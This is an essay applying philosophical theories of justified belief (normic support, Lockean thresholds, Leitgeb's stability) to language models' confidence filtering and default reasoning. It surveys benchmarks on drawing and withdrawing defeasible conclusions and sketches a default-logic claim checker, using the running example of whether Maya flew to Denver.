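Martin Smith's *What Else Justification Could Be* gives a different reason for rejecting the claim about a lottery ticket. Suppose a computer picks its background colour at random, with 999,999 chances in a million of blue and one of red. You know this but haven't seen the screen. Bruce knows nothing about the settings but looks at the screen and sees blue. If you believed the screen was blue, you would have a 99.9999% chance of being right. Bruce's chance is probably lower, because people sometimes hallucinate or misjudge a colour in odd lighting. Even so, Bruce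 seems entitled to say that the screen is blue, while you should say only that it almost certainly is.

Smith's explanation depends on what would follow if you or Bruce were wrong. If Bruce sees blue and the screen is red, something must explain the mistake, such as a trick of the light. If the random process picked red, there is nothing to explain, because red was a possible result. Evidence gives a conclusion normic support if, given that evidence, we would need an explanation if the conclusion were false but not if it were true. Smith argues that we are justified in believing a conclusion only if our evidence gives it normic support, however probable it is.

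More formally, E normically supports P if P is true in all the most normal situations where E is true. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor use the same condition for default conclusions, but Smith also says what "normal" means. Littlejohn (2020) emphasises in *Justification knowledge and normality* that normality in Smith's sense concerns explanation rather than frequency.

"She flew" passes this test. If Maya booked the flight and didn't take it, there must be some explanation, such as illness or a missed alarm. "She did not sit in 14C" fails because her sitting there would need no such explanation, since she had to sit somewhere.

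Smith applies the same test to assertion. Bob has a ticket in a 100-ticket local lottery and another in a million-ticket national lottery. He watches the local draw on television and hears someone else's number. The announcer might have misread it, so Bob is more likely to be wrong about losing the local lottery than about losing the national one, whose result he hasn't seen. Yet he can reasonably say he has lost the local lottery and throw away that ticket, while he shouldn't say he has lost the national lottery or throw away his ticket for it.

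Timothy Williamson and John Hawthorne draw a stricter conclusion from such cases, that we should assert only what we know. By that standard, an assistant would have been wrong to state Maya's trip as fact if she overslept, however good its reasoning was. Smith replies that the lottery case doesn't require such a strict rule, because normic support also explains why it is wrong to assert that a ticket has lost.

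### Objections to normic support

Richard Foley argued that our evidence that a lottery ticket will lose is as strong as our evidence for most of what we believe, such as that a room we have just left still has furniture in it. Rejecting the belief about the ticket therefore seems to lead to scepticism about these other beliefs. Smith answers that the two beliefs have different kinds of support. If the room turned out to be empty, there would have to be an explanation, such as a very quick burglary, whereas a winning ticket needs no special explanation.

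Hawthorne's heart attack example is harder to deal with. We have good statistical grounds to expect that an apparently healthy person won't soon die of a heart attack. Smith thinks this belief has normic support, because such a death would need explaining. But the same reasoning applies to every apparently healthy person in a country, so it supports the conclusion that none of them will soon die of a heart attack, which we know is false. Smith doesn't find this result clearly disastrous, but it would be disastrous for a hospital to plan its emergency services around it.

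The underlying difficulty is that normic support doesn't weaken when we combine conclusions. Smith imagines 50 dinner guests who have all promised to come, each with a 90% chance of doing so. Any absence would need an explanation, so the promises normically support the claim that everyone will come. If the guests' chances are independent, the probability that everyone comes is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 1 in 200.

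Normality can also differ from frequency in a single case. In another of Smith's examples, Tim normally gets home by six, even though roadworks have delayed him day after day. Similarly, if most people with a certain kind of booking failed to travel, and each failure had an explanation, their bookings might still normically support the claim that they flew, but an assistant that asserted this would usually be wrong.

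Smith proposes normic support only as a necessary condition for justification, which leaves room for a hybrid view that also requires a minimum probability. Smith finds the hybrid view attractive but also explores a more radical one, under which you may believe that all 50 guests will come. The hybrid seems much safer for anyone who has to act on an answer.

It also isn't always clear what calls for explanation. Suppose Sue buys one ticket in a 100-ticket lottery every year. Her chance of winning fifty years running is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰, the same as her chance of winning once in a lottery with 10¹⁰⁰ tickets. Many people feel they know she won't win fifty years running, but don't feel they know she would lose the single larger lottery. Smith attributes the difference to a bias against believing that chance can produce patterns. A filter based on what seems to need explaining could have the same bias.

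### In defence of thresholds

The Lockean thesis, named after John Locke, holds that we should believe a claim when we are confident enough of it. Dorst argues in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy* that the thesis follows from the aim of having accurate beliefs. *Dutch Strategies Accuracy Dominance Lockean Beliefs and their Plannings* (2025) sets out the main theorem. If a true belief has value T and a false one has a negative value F, believing a claim has positive expected value when our confidence in it is greater than −F/(T − F). If a true belief earns 1 point and a false one loses L points, this becomes L/(1 + L), the familiar threshold for answering instead of abstaining.

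On this view, the inconsistent beliefs about the lottery are worth holding because they score better than suspending judgement. If a true belief earns 1 point and a false one loses 9, the threshold for belief is 0.9. Someone who believes of each of the 1,000 tickets that it will lose scores 999 − 9 = 990, while someone who suspends judgement about every ticket scores 0. The threshold theorist therefore gives up the assumption that if we accept each of several claims, we may also accept their conjunction. Authors do something similar when they stand by every sentence in a book but admit in the preface that it probably contains a mistake.

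This is a strong reply if we only want to collect true beliefs. The theorem assumes that the value of a set of beliefs is the sum of the values of its members, so a contradiction between them adds no penalty. That assumption is less plausible for an assistant whose users will draw conclusions from several of its claims at once. The sum also doesn't measure usefulness, so an assistant could raise its total by listing seats in which Maya probably didn't sit.

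Another reply is that believing something doesn't require much confidence. John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre argue for this from ordinary remarks such as "I think it's raining, but I'm not sure". They think it is reasonable to believe that one's lottery ticket will lose. *Strong belief is ordinary* replies that English has other expressions for belief that fail their tests for weakness, so our ordinary concept of belief may not be weak even if "think" and "believe" are.

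For a language model, the standard for assertion matters more. "I think she wasn't in 14C" may be acceptable even if "She wasn't in 14C" is not, and an answer without a hedge is normally an assertion.

### Leitgeb's stability theory

Hannes Leitgeb's stability theory, first published in 2013, is meant to keep a probability threshold for belief without accepting contradictions. A claim is stable if its probability stays above one half when we learn anything compatible with it. Our strongest belief, the one that implies all the others, must be stable. Everything we believe then follows from a single claim, so our beliefs are consistent and we may combine them freely.

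Suppose we believe that ticket 7 will lose, and then learn that the winner is either 7 or 8. The probability that 7 will lose falls to one half, so the belief wasn't stable. The same applies to every ticket, so we can believe only that some ticket will win.

The results for Maya depend on which possibilities we distinguish. If we ask only whether she flew, the probability that she did is 0.85, and learning anything compatible with that claim would not lower it to one half. The claim is therefore stable, and we may believe it. If we also distinguish the 180 seats, we could learn that she either stayed at home or sat in 14C. The initial probabilities of these are 0.15 and about 0.005, so the probability that she flew would fall to about 3%. The claim is no longer stable, although nothing about her booking has changed. To believe it, we would need to be more than 180/181, or about 99.4%, sure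 from the start that she flew.

Leitgeb accepts that rational belief depends on how we divide up the possibilities. This is reasonable up to a point, since people become more cautious when they consider more ways of being wrong. But it would be strange for an assistant to stop believing that Maya took her trip because someone asked where she sat.

Rott (2017), in *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States*, argues that Leitgeb's theory may be too sceptical for real life. As Douven and Rott explain, Rott calculated how likely a randomly chosen set of probabilities is to yield informative beliefs under different theories. A similar theory by Hanti Lin and Kevin Kelly was much more likely to yield such beliefs than Leitgeb's.

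The theory still has supporters. *Probability of Guilt* (Günther 2025) uses it to argue that a court should find a defendant guilty exactly when it is rational to believe the defendant is guilty. Courts face a version of the lottery paradox. If 990 of the 1,000 people in a stadium got in by climbing the fence, a randomly chosen spectator probably didn't pay, but few people would convict anyone on that evidence alone.

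### What this means for a confidence filter

Philosophers still disagree about how to resolve the lottery paradox. The most common response is to deny that high probability is enough for rational belief. A substantial minority keeps the probability threshold and instead denies that someone who rationally believes each of several claims can always rationally believe their conjunction.

| Theory | She flew (85%) | She did not sit in 14C (99.5%) |
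|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.9 | Withhold | Accept |
| Pollock's collective defeat | Accept | Withhold |
| Smith's normic support | Supported | Not supported |
| Leitgeb's stability, seats distinguished | Withhold | Withhold |

All four reject "She sat in seat 14C", but they disagree about what else a confidence filter would remove and what it would let through.

If threshold theorists are right, a confidence filter is the correct design, and a developer only has to choose the penalty for errors and make the confidence scores accurate. But whenever the system combines claims it has already accepted, it must calculate a new probability rather than treat those claims as established facts.

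If Pollock or Smith is right, the filter lacks information that better calibration cannot supply, namely whether a claim depends on a reason that applies to this case or only on the odds. Leitgeb's theory instead requires the probabilities of all the relevant possibilities and a decision about which possibilities the question makes relevant.

Smith's hybrid view suggests a workable compromise that requires a claim to have both an undefeated argument and a minimum probability. With a minimum of 0.75, an assistant could conclude that Maya flew but would make no claim about where she didn't sit. If it then learned that only 40% of people with bookings like hers travel, it could no longer conclude that she flew, even though everyone who didn't travel had a good excuse.

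## How well language models draw and withdraw default conclusions

Smith's hybrid standard requires an assistant to find an argument for a claim and check that nothing known defeats it. To do this, a language model must draw a conclusion from a rule that has exceptions, withdraw the conclusion when an exception applies, and keep it when new information is irrelevant. Some models could already draw simple default conclusions well in 2023 and 2024. These models have been worse at withdrawing conclusions at the right time, and results vary widely between models.

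### Accepting default conclusions

*Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tested 28 models from 2023 and 2024 on 20 patterns of default reasoning, including the Tweety and Nixon examples. A typical question gives the premises "Dogs have a tail" and "David is a dog", and asks whether we can defeasibly infer that David has a tail. The models answered yes or no, and the paper compared their answers with expert judgements from the literature.

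On the 15 least controversial patterns, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both scored about 96%, where guessing would give 50%. Seven models scored near chance and three well below it. The models gave similar answers when the questions were about invented animals such as "zarpies", so they weren't mainly recalling facts about dogs and birds.

These models are now very old, and much smaller ones do well on comparable tests. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, scores 94% on LogicNMR, which states its default rules explicitly, and 93% on BoardgameQA, where a model must resolve contradictions by following stated preferences between sources.

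The older models accepted default conclusions less often when the premises mentioned an irrelevant exception. On average, they accepted the simple inference about a single individual 80.5% of the time, but only 59% of the time when the premises also mentioned a second individual that was an exception, such as a dog called Chuck with no tail. "Dogs have a tail" allows for exceptions like Chuck, so his missing tail is no reason to withdraw the conclusion that David, another dog, has one.

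Results also depended on the wording. Kirkpatrick and Sterken also tested this pattern with "reasonably infer" in place of "defeasibly infer", which is closer to what an ordinary user would write. Models' scores on the two versions correlated at only 0.47, so a high score on the technical wording is weak evidence of how a model handles everyday requests.

### Confusing defaults with universal rules

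A model can accept a default conclusion for the wrong reason, by reading "dogs have a tail" as "all dogs have a tail". To test for this, Kirkpatrick and Sterken also asked the models whether the conclusion followed deductively, which it would only if the rule were universal. On average, the models correctly said no only 25.1% of the time.

The published accuracies imply the following rates of "yes" answers, averaged over all 28 models.

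| Premises and question | Correct answer | Answered "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs have a tail. Can we defeasibly infer that David has one? | Yes | 80.5% |
| Dogs have a tail. Does it deductively follow that David has one? | No | about 75% |
| All dogs have a tail. Does it deductively follow that David has one? | Yes | about 75% |
| Dogs have a tail, but David doesn't. Can we defeasibly infer that he has one? | No | about 13% |

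The first three rates are almost the same, although the second question has a different correct answer. The last row shows that the models usually rejected a conclusion that the premises directly contradicted, so the rates aren't similar just because the models said yes to everything. The models seem to have judged whether the conclusion fitted the premises, but not how strongly the premises supported it.

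Models that were better at accepting the default conclusion were also more likely to wrongly call it deductively valid (the correlation between the two accuracies was −0.68). Such a model would keep Maya's trip to Denver in its answer but might present it as certain.

### Literalism in step-by-step answers

Asking the models to reason step by step before answering mostly made them less accurate, although this method often improves a model's answers. Among the 18 models that scored above 75% without it, step-by-step prompting lowered accuracy by an average of 11 points. Three older open models, Yi Chat 34B and two versions of Llama 2, account for more than half of the total loss, and without them the average loss is about 6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o improved, by 5 and 17 points.

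Kirkpatrick and Sterken read wrong answers from three of the models and identified four kinds of error:

- treating a default as a universal rule, so that any exception refutes it;
- demanding deductive certainty, or misunderstanding what "defeasible" means;
- relying too heavily on how frequently the rule holds;
- reasoning sensibly and then giving an answer that doesn't match.

The first two amount to literalism, because they lead a model to reject conclusions that the premises support but don't guarantee. In one case, the premises were that hummingbirds drink nectar, that Henry and Frank are hummingbirds, that Frank doesn't drink nectar and that Henry is quick. Gemini 1.5 Flash correctly wrote that Henry likely drinks nectar and that the inference was "defeasible – meaning it could be false". But it then treated that qualification as a reason to reject the conclusion, answering that we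 can't defeasibly infer that Henry drinks nectar.

The same model rejected the inference from "Spiders spin webs" to "Brave spiders spin webs", partly because it was "not logically guaranteed". Kirkpatrick and Sterken classify this as a statistical error, but it looks like another case of the model rejecting an inference because it isn't certain.

The paper suggests that step-by-step prompting may cause overthinking or expose a poor grasp of defaults that short answers hide. Either could be true of the models tested. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, which is different from asking an older model to explain itself, so the 11-point loss is weak evidence about current models.

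### Judging whether new information matters

*Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING* (Allaway and McKeown, 2025) tests whether models can tell how new information affects a default conclusion. Its dataset has about 95,000 questions about whether one kind of animal inherits a property from a broader kind. For example, if cats sleep in trees and a Wumox, an invented animal, is a cat, the default conclusion is that Wumoxes sleep in trees. The model then receives another fact and must choose whether the conclusion is now more likely, less likely or unaffected.

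The researchers tested 12 models, all now old. The table gives the accuracy of two of them on questions of each type.

| New information | Correct label | Llama 3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leopards are cats and sleep in trees | More likely | 99.9% | 0.8% |
| Cheetahs are cats and do not sleep in trees | Less likely | 94.2% | 98.6% |
| Dogs are not cats and do not sleep in trees | Unaffected | 0.0% | 100% |
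| Cats sleep in beds | Unaffected | 2.1% | 94.3% |

The best of the 12 models reached an overall F1 score of about 0.64, where 1 is perfect. Most of the models recognised support better than exceptions, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were better at recognising exceptions. GPT-4o treated supporting evidence as irrelevant, while Llama 3 treated almost everything as relevant.

GPT-4o's answer about leopards doesn't match how people reason. When Allaway and McKeown gave 390 of the questions to human annotators, the annotators' answers matched the labels 96% of the time, excluding two disputed question types. One could still defend GPT-4o's answer using default logic, in which the rule about cats already supports the conclusion about Wumoxes and another example of the rule adds nothing.

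Those disputed types weaken the benchmark. One uses exceptions such as "moose that have lost their teeth do not have teeth", which some annotators thought had no bearing on other moose. The other uses support from unrelated species, such as koalas that sleep in trees. With both included, annotators matched the labels only 79% of the time, so a model with ordinary judgement would also lose marks.

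The benchmark is still difficult for newer models. Qwen3.5-4B, which scores above 90% on the two tests with explicit rules, gets 70% on this one. Judging how much an example matters may be harder than applying a stated rule, but the disputed labels probably account for some of the difference.

### Withdrawing a conclusion

An assistant often learns about an exception only after it has answered. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) reproduces this with conversations that reveal one fact at a time. A program builds each conversation from a graph of default rules and exceptions. After each new fact, the program traces the paths through the graph to work out whether the correct answer is "yes", "no" or "unknown". The subjects have invented names such as "Kitylu" and "Atool", so a model can't answer from remembered facts, such as that penguins don't fly.

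The researchers evaluated nine models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning. To measure how well each model revised its conclusions, they took the turns just after it had answered "yes" and compared its accuracy on updates that supported the conclusion with its accuracy on updates that defeated it. A large gap means that the model handled supporting updates much better than defeating ones.

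| Model | Gap, default rules | Gap, inherited properties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 points | 25 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 points | 0 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 points | 30 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55 points | 36 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9 points | 25 points |
| Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning | 1 point | 7 points |

With default rules, GPT-5.1 responded correctly to only 3.5% of defeating updates, which are new facts that should make a model withdraw a conclusion. For example, a model would fail if it still answered that Maya flew to Denver after reading that she cancelled her booking.

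Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for one's beliefs and resist evidence against them. The gap could also come from inertia. A model that always repeated its last answer, without judging the evidence, would get every supporting update right and every defeating update wrong, a gap of 100 points.

The second question in each turn helps somewhat to decide between these explanations. In the conversations about default rules, the models also had to label each update as strengthening the conclusion, weakening it or having no effect. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the defeating updates as weakening, but gave the right answer about the conclusion after only 20.3% of them. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 85.1% correctly and revised correctly after 14.9%. Both models usually identified the effect of the evidence, so they weren't blindly repeating their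 earlier answers.

Sadhu and colleagues conclude that models understand the update but fail to revise the belief. That is plausible, but in ordinary English, evidence can weaken a conclusion and still leave it more likely than not. A model could therefore label an update as weakening and still answer "yes" without contradicting itself. Some of the mismatch may be disagreement about how much evidence is enough to defeat a default.

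The labels also depended on the order of the questions. When the researchers asked for the label before the answer, Gemma 4 31B's accuracy in labelling defeating updates fell from 97% to 26%. In the same order, the gap for Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning rose from 67 to 82 points. Developers therefore can't assume that asking a model to assess new evidence first will make it revise its conclusion.

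Extended reasoning almost eliminated Qwen3-32B's gap on default rules, which is the clearest sign that a model can overcome the problem. But GPT-5-mini also reasons before answering, and its gap was still 67 points. The study included only two such configurations, so we can't say how much reasoning usually helps. It also didn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

Models can make the opposite mistake and withdraw a conclusion for no good reason. In conversations about branching families of animals or objects, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly changed its answer after 36% of updates about an unrelated branch. GPT-5.1 and Gemma 4 31B did so less than 1% of the time. A test needs to measure both willingness to revise and stability, because a model that revises too readily would score well on the first alone and a model that never revises would score well on the second alone.

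### Writing an exception without losing the rule

If we learn that polar bears stay active in winter, we should stop expecting them to hibernate but keep that expectation for other bears. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *DeFAb*, test whether models can repair a set of rules in this way. They use three kinds of task, illustrated here with bears:

- In fact completion, the model supplies a missing fact, such as that a grizzly is a bear.
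- In rule abduction, it supplies a missing default, such as "bears hibernate". "Mammals hibernate" would be too broad.
- In exception writing, it blocks the conclusion that polar bears hibernate without blocking it for other bears.

A program then checks whether the repair works and whether it has removed any other conclusion that should stand.

In the first version of the work, from June 2026, the best of four frontier models got 65% on rule abduction, but only 23.5% when Cooper and Velasquez counted the worst result over four phrasings of each problem. A conventional logic solver got 100% in under 50 microseconds per problem.

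A rewritten version published in October used new tasks and newer models, and its results were very different. Each model attempted the same 336 tasks with two styles of prompt.

| Model | Solved, direct prompt | Solved, structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 336 | 336 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 336 | 336 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 133 | 336 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 306 | 244 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 273 | 38 |
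| Kimi-K2.6 | 205 | 99 |

Most of the failures had little to do with defeasible reasoning. Of the 1,054 failed responses, 652 broke the required answer format, 366 reached the output limit, and the other 36 were well-formed but wrong. Of the 3,014 answers the program could check, about 99% were right. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved every task with one prompt and fewer than half with the other, although the logical problems were identical.

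We can't measure progress by comparing the two versions, because the October tasks come from a different source, a database of gene functions. Formatting problems probably also lowered the June scores. In that version, the scoring program couldn't parse 81% of Kimi-K2.5's responses.

The perfect scores are also limited in what they show, because only 36 of the 336 tasks involve exceptions, and a model can pass those with an exception that names a single case. In the bear example, it could exempt one polar bear, and the rules would still imply that every other polar bear hibernates. Cooper and Velasquez have designed tasks that require the exception to cover similar cases, but have not yet reported how models do on them.

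Models can also make exceptions too broad. *ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) gives models several small artificial worlds in which some individuals violate a default. The model must write one rule that identifies the abnormal individuals in every world while declaring as few individuals abnormal as possible. A solver checks the result exactly. The strongest of the models that most often produced valid rules still declared about 1 to 1.5 more individuals abnormal per world than the minimum. GPT-5.4 came closer to the minimum, but its rules were more complicated and less often valid.

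An unnecessary exception causes the same problem as over-abstention, because the default no longer supports a conclusion about an individual that may be normal. An extreme case would be an assistant that learned of Maya's cancellation and then stopped expecting anyone from Boston to take their flight.

### Finding out why an argument fails

Deveci and colleagues' ArgGYM benchmark contains 1,440 problems about conflicting arguments, 120 for each of 12 tasks. In most tasks, a program computes which arguments survive by finding the grounded extension, as in the example of Maya and the colleague who reports seeing her in Boston. The model must analyse the arguments in some tasks and change the outcome in others, for example by adding a counterargument.

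Of the 18 models tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, solving 82.4% of the problems completely. It completely solved only 57.5% of the defeat diagnosis problems, where a model must find where support for a rejected claim fails and identify the arguments responsible. With partial credit, its average score on these problems was 93.6 out of 100. The comparison didn't include Claude models or OpenAI's commercial models.

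An assistant that can tell only that the argument for Maya's trip has failed can't choose between reporting that she seems to have stayed in Boston and admitting that it doesn't know where she was. It also needs to diagnose why the argument failed.

Models' analyses are often only partly correct, and the gap between their partial scores and their rate of fully correct answers grows as problems become more complicated. Qwen3.5-27B correctly identified the status of every claim in 72.5% of the simplest third of problems but only 10% of the most complicated third. Its partial score fell much less, from 95.1 to 84.5. Its answers to the most complicated problems would contain mostly sound judgements but usually at least one mistake, which is a problem if the user needs every judgement to be right.

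The models were also less accurate with some methods of comparing arguments. One method judges an argument by its last defeasible step and another by its weakest part. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 92.9% of problems that used the first method and 71.8% of those that used the second. The two sets contain different problems, so the gap may have other causes. Almost all the problems are written in symbols, so it is unclear how well the results carry over to arguments in ordinary language.

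### Hallucination as a misapplied default

Some false answers come from applying a sensible default where a known exception holds. Suppose someone wants to take their car to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that many models recommend walking. People normally walk such short distances, but in this case they need to bring the car.

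Hu and colleagues' TRAPQA benchmark has 500 everyday questions with a similar trap. Each question contains all the information needed to answer it correctly. In one, payroll accepts scanned receipts, but a toll agency needs the original receipt for a refund, so the user should give payroll a copy. A model recommended giving it the original. The error rates were 3.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.8% for GPT-5.2, 16.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36.4% for DeepSeek V3.2.

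A second part of the benchmark tests stored knowledge. Each of its 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. The model must choose between the two names. Separate questions checked whether the model knew the decisive fact about each person.

| Model | Wrong answers | Wrong when it knew both facts | Share of errors where it knew both facts |
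|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low reasoning | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2, low reasoning | 11.8% | 7.9% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low reasoning | 23.9% | 19.0% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55% |

Most errors in the low-reasoning settings therefore happened even though the model could state the relevant facts when asked directly. Some of those direct answers may have been lucky guesses, so these shares could be somewhat too high. But when the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight configurations made no errors and the worst erred 3.4% of the time. The models could compare the candidates when given the facts, but they often failed to retrieve and use those facts on their own.

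Hu and colleagues explain the errors as shortcuts learned from training text. In their mathematical model, a prompt activates both a correct line of reasoning and a more familiar but wrong one. The odds in favour of the wrong answer are roughly the ratio of how often the two lines of reasoning appeared in training, multiplied by the ratio of how strongly each leads to its answer. The language model therefore answers wrongly if the wrong line of reasoning was common enough in training.

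This result assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the balance between the two, which is close to assuming the failure it is meant to explain. Hu and colleagues also couldn't measure the frequencies, because they had no access to the models' training data. They did test one simple version of the idea, that models favour the more famous scientist, but every configuration made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one.

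Describing these errors as misapplied defaults is our interpretation. It fits the everyday questions well, since "people walk short distances" and "hand in the original receipt" are reasonable rules with exceptions. It fits the errors about scientists less well, because an association between a name and a university or a prize isn't a rule about what normally happens.

Misapplied defaults and fabrications call for different remedies. Seat 14C is a fabrication that no accepted rule supports, so an assistant should leave it out. The recommendation to walk to the car wash misapplies an accepted rule, because the question contains a defeater. Removing every conclusion that depends on a default would prevent this mistake, but it would also remove all the correct default conclusions. Abstaining would also be a poor response, because a model that checked for exceptions could give the right answer.

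A confidence filter may not catch such errors either, because the model was often confident in its wrong answers. Hu and colleagues tested several detection methods on the scientist questions with Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model. Methods based on uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.58, and those based on internal activations had 0.57 to 0.66 (chance is 0.5). Checking each answer against both scientists' full profiles had an AUROC of 0.99, but the other methods had no access to those profiles.

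### Default reasoning before and after truthfulness training

None of these studies tests the same model's default reasoning before and after training for truthfulness or abstention, which would be the most direct way to find out whether suppressing hallucination also suppresses default conclusions.

The indirect evidence is mixed. R-Tuning made a Llama model abstain on most school maths problems, and an "Unknown" option caused Abstention Inflation on logic problems. Default reasoning could suffer as much or perhaps more, because default conclusions really are uncertain. But TruthRL preserved the same Llama model's maths ability, so any loss probably depends on the training method.

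Deveci and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-4B before and after training it in defeasible reasoning. They used reinforcement learning on newly generated ArgGYM problems and rewarded the model mainly for complete solutions. Its success rate on problems it hadn't seen rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. Most of the gain came from tasks that require changing the outcome of an argument, where success rose from 24.4% to 80.0%. On tasks that require analysing arguments, it rose only from 16.4% to 26.6%.

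The improvement carried over to few other tests of default reasoning. Scores rose by 1 to 2 points on LogicNMR, BoardgameQA and a third test about strengthening and weakening evidence. Scores on DEFREASING and Belief-R didn't change. Belief-R tests whether a model revises an earlier conclusion when new evidence requires it, which the model almost never did, before or after training. On 440 yes-or-no questions about non-monotonic reasoning from LogicBench, its score fell by 2 points overall and by almost 7 points on one type of question about exceptions.

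These results come from one small model and one training run, and Deveci and colleagues didn't measure hallucination. But they show that training can improve one part of defeasible reasoning while leaving another unchanged or slightly worse. A study of truthfulness training would therefore need to report separately how often a model accepts undefeated conclusions, withdraws defeated ones and ignores irrelevant updates. If a model learned to answer "unknown" more often, its gains on problems where that is correct could offset its losses on conclusions it used to draw, and a single accuracy score wouldn't show those losses. Conversations with invented words, like those of Sadhu and colleagues, would suit such a study because the model couldn't make up for the losses by recalling facts.

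## Checking a model's claims against explicit defaults

When Sadhu and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a fact that defeated its conclusion, the model usually recognised that the fact weakened the conclusion but repeated it anyway. A developer might avoid this by having the model find the relevant facts and rules and an ordinary program work out what follows from them. The program could use default consequence instead of the strict entailment in VeriGray's definitions, which put Maya's trip to Denver in the same class as seat 14C.

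We devised the procedure below by combining the formal theories with parts of existing systems, so the results for those systems are only indirect evidence of how well it would work.

### From an answer to five verdicts

The checker would take these steps:

1. Split the answer into separate claims. "Maya flew to Denver on 3 March and sat in seat 14C" contains two, and only one of them is reasonable.
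2. State the evidence for each claim and the default it relies on, if any. The trip relies on the booking and on the default that people normally take the flights they book.
3. Search the evidence for defeaters, and the list of accepted defaults for more specific rules.
4. Compute the claim's status.
5. Assert the claim, mark it as an inference, drop it or query it.

The search for defeaters should cover every part of the argument. *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018) describes ASPIC+, a framework that allows attacks on an argument's premises and its defeasible inferences. For Maya's trip, the checker should look for reasons to doubt the booking record, reasons to think the default doesn't apply to her, and evidence that she was somewhere else.

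To compute a status, let D be the file, K the strict general knowledge the checker may use, and Δ the accepted defaults, with more specific ones taking priority. An argument for a claim s is a chain of strict rules and defaults that starts from D, ends in s and doesn't contradict itself. "Extension" here means one that respects these priorities.

| Verdict | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed | D and K together entail s | Assert |
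| Default-supported | s is not entailed but is in every extension | Keep and mark as an inference |
| Contested | s is in some extensions but not all | Report the conflict or query |
| Defeated | s is in no extension, but there is an argument for it | Drop |
| Unsupported | There is no argument for s | Drop or query |

Some sets of defaults have no extension. Every claim is then trivially in every extension, so the checker should report an error rather than approve every claim.

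The procedure can give any of the five verdicts in Maya's case, depending on what else is in the file. The last column is for the case where a colleague reports seeing her in Boston on the evening of 3 March and such reports are normally right.

| Claim | Booking only | Booking and cancellation | Booking and sighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| She booked a morning flight | Entailed | Entailed | Entailed |
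| She flew to Denver | Default-supported | Defeated | Contested |
| She sat in seat 14C | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported |

VeriGray's definitions would label the claims in the last two rows Fabricated in every column. Under the new definition, the trip to Denver and the seat get different verdicts in every column. If the colleague's diary then shows that the sighting was a day earlier, the trip becomes default-supported again.

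Querying means looking for more evidence or asking the user. It is better than silence when a claim is contested, because the user may be able to settle the conflict. An assistant given both the booking and the sighting could ask whether Maya changed her flight.

A claim supported by defaults can still be improbable, especially at the end of a long chain. If a conclusion depends on five independent defaults that each hold 85% of the time, all five hold only 44% of the time. A checker should therefore also require a minimum probability, as Smith's hybrid standard does.

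### Running default logic with a language model

*MultiLogicNMR(er)* (Xiu and Liu, 2025) covers the fourth step. Its problems give a model about a dozen facts and ten default rules in English, then ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Many of the problems have several extensions. In a medical example, John's chest pain suggests acid reflux by one default. When we learn that he is also short of breath, another default suggests a heart attack. There are now two extensions, so a sceptical reasoner withdraws the conclusion about acid reflux. A doctor would want to hear about both possibilities, so dropping every contested claim would be a mistake.

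The MultiLogicNMRer system finds extensions by keeping two lists. The lower bound contains statements that must be in the extension, and the upper bound contains those that could be. An example of a default rule is "If Maya booked the flight, she flew, unless she cancelled."

1. At the start, the lower bound contains only the booking. The upper bound contains the booking, the trip and the cancellation.
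2. No fact or rule leads to the cancellation, so it leaves the upper bound.
3. The exception is now impossible, so the rule applies and the trip enters the lower bound.
4. The two lists match, so the system has found an extension.

If the lists stop changing before they match, the system picks an undecided statement and explores one branch with it and one without it. A language model does nearly all the small steps, such as replacing "someone" with a name or applying one rule, and a conventional program controls their order.

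Xiu and Liu compared this with giving the model worked examples, and with having it translate the whole problem into a logic program for a solver. The table shows accuracy in sceptical reasoning, first on problems in a fixed template and then on the same problems in more varied English. Guessing would give about 33%.

| Model | Worked examples | Translation and solver | MultiLogicNMRer |
|---|---|---|---|
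| GPT-4o-mini | 52.6%, 38.8% | 64.3%, 35.7% | 74.9%, 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.6%, 45.9% | 38.7%, 36.0% | 82.0%, 55.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 43.1%, 40.7% | 37.8%, 33.3% | 75.3%, 53.3% |

Three graduate students got 89.3% on a sample of the template problems. MultiLogicNMRer came much closer than the other methods, but it lost 17 to 26 points when the wording varied. Translation fell to roughly chance, even though the solver is always correct. The models tested are now old, and current ones probably translate better.

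The model's errors on varied wording would matter a great deal in a claim checker. The model sometimes treated an exception as a condition of the rule, which would turn "she flew unless she cancelled" into "she flew if she cancelled". It also failed to connect "exhibits an essence of purity" with a rule about someone who "embodies purity".

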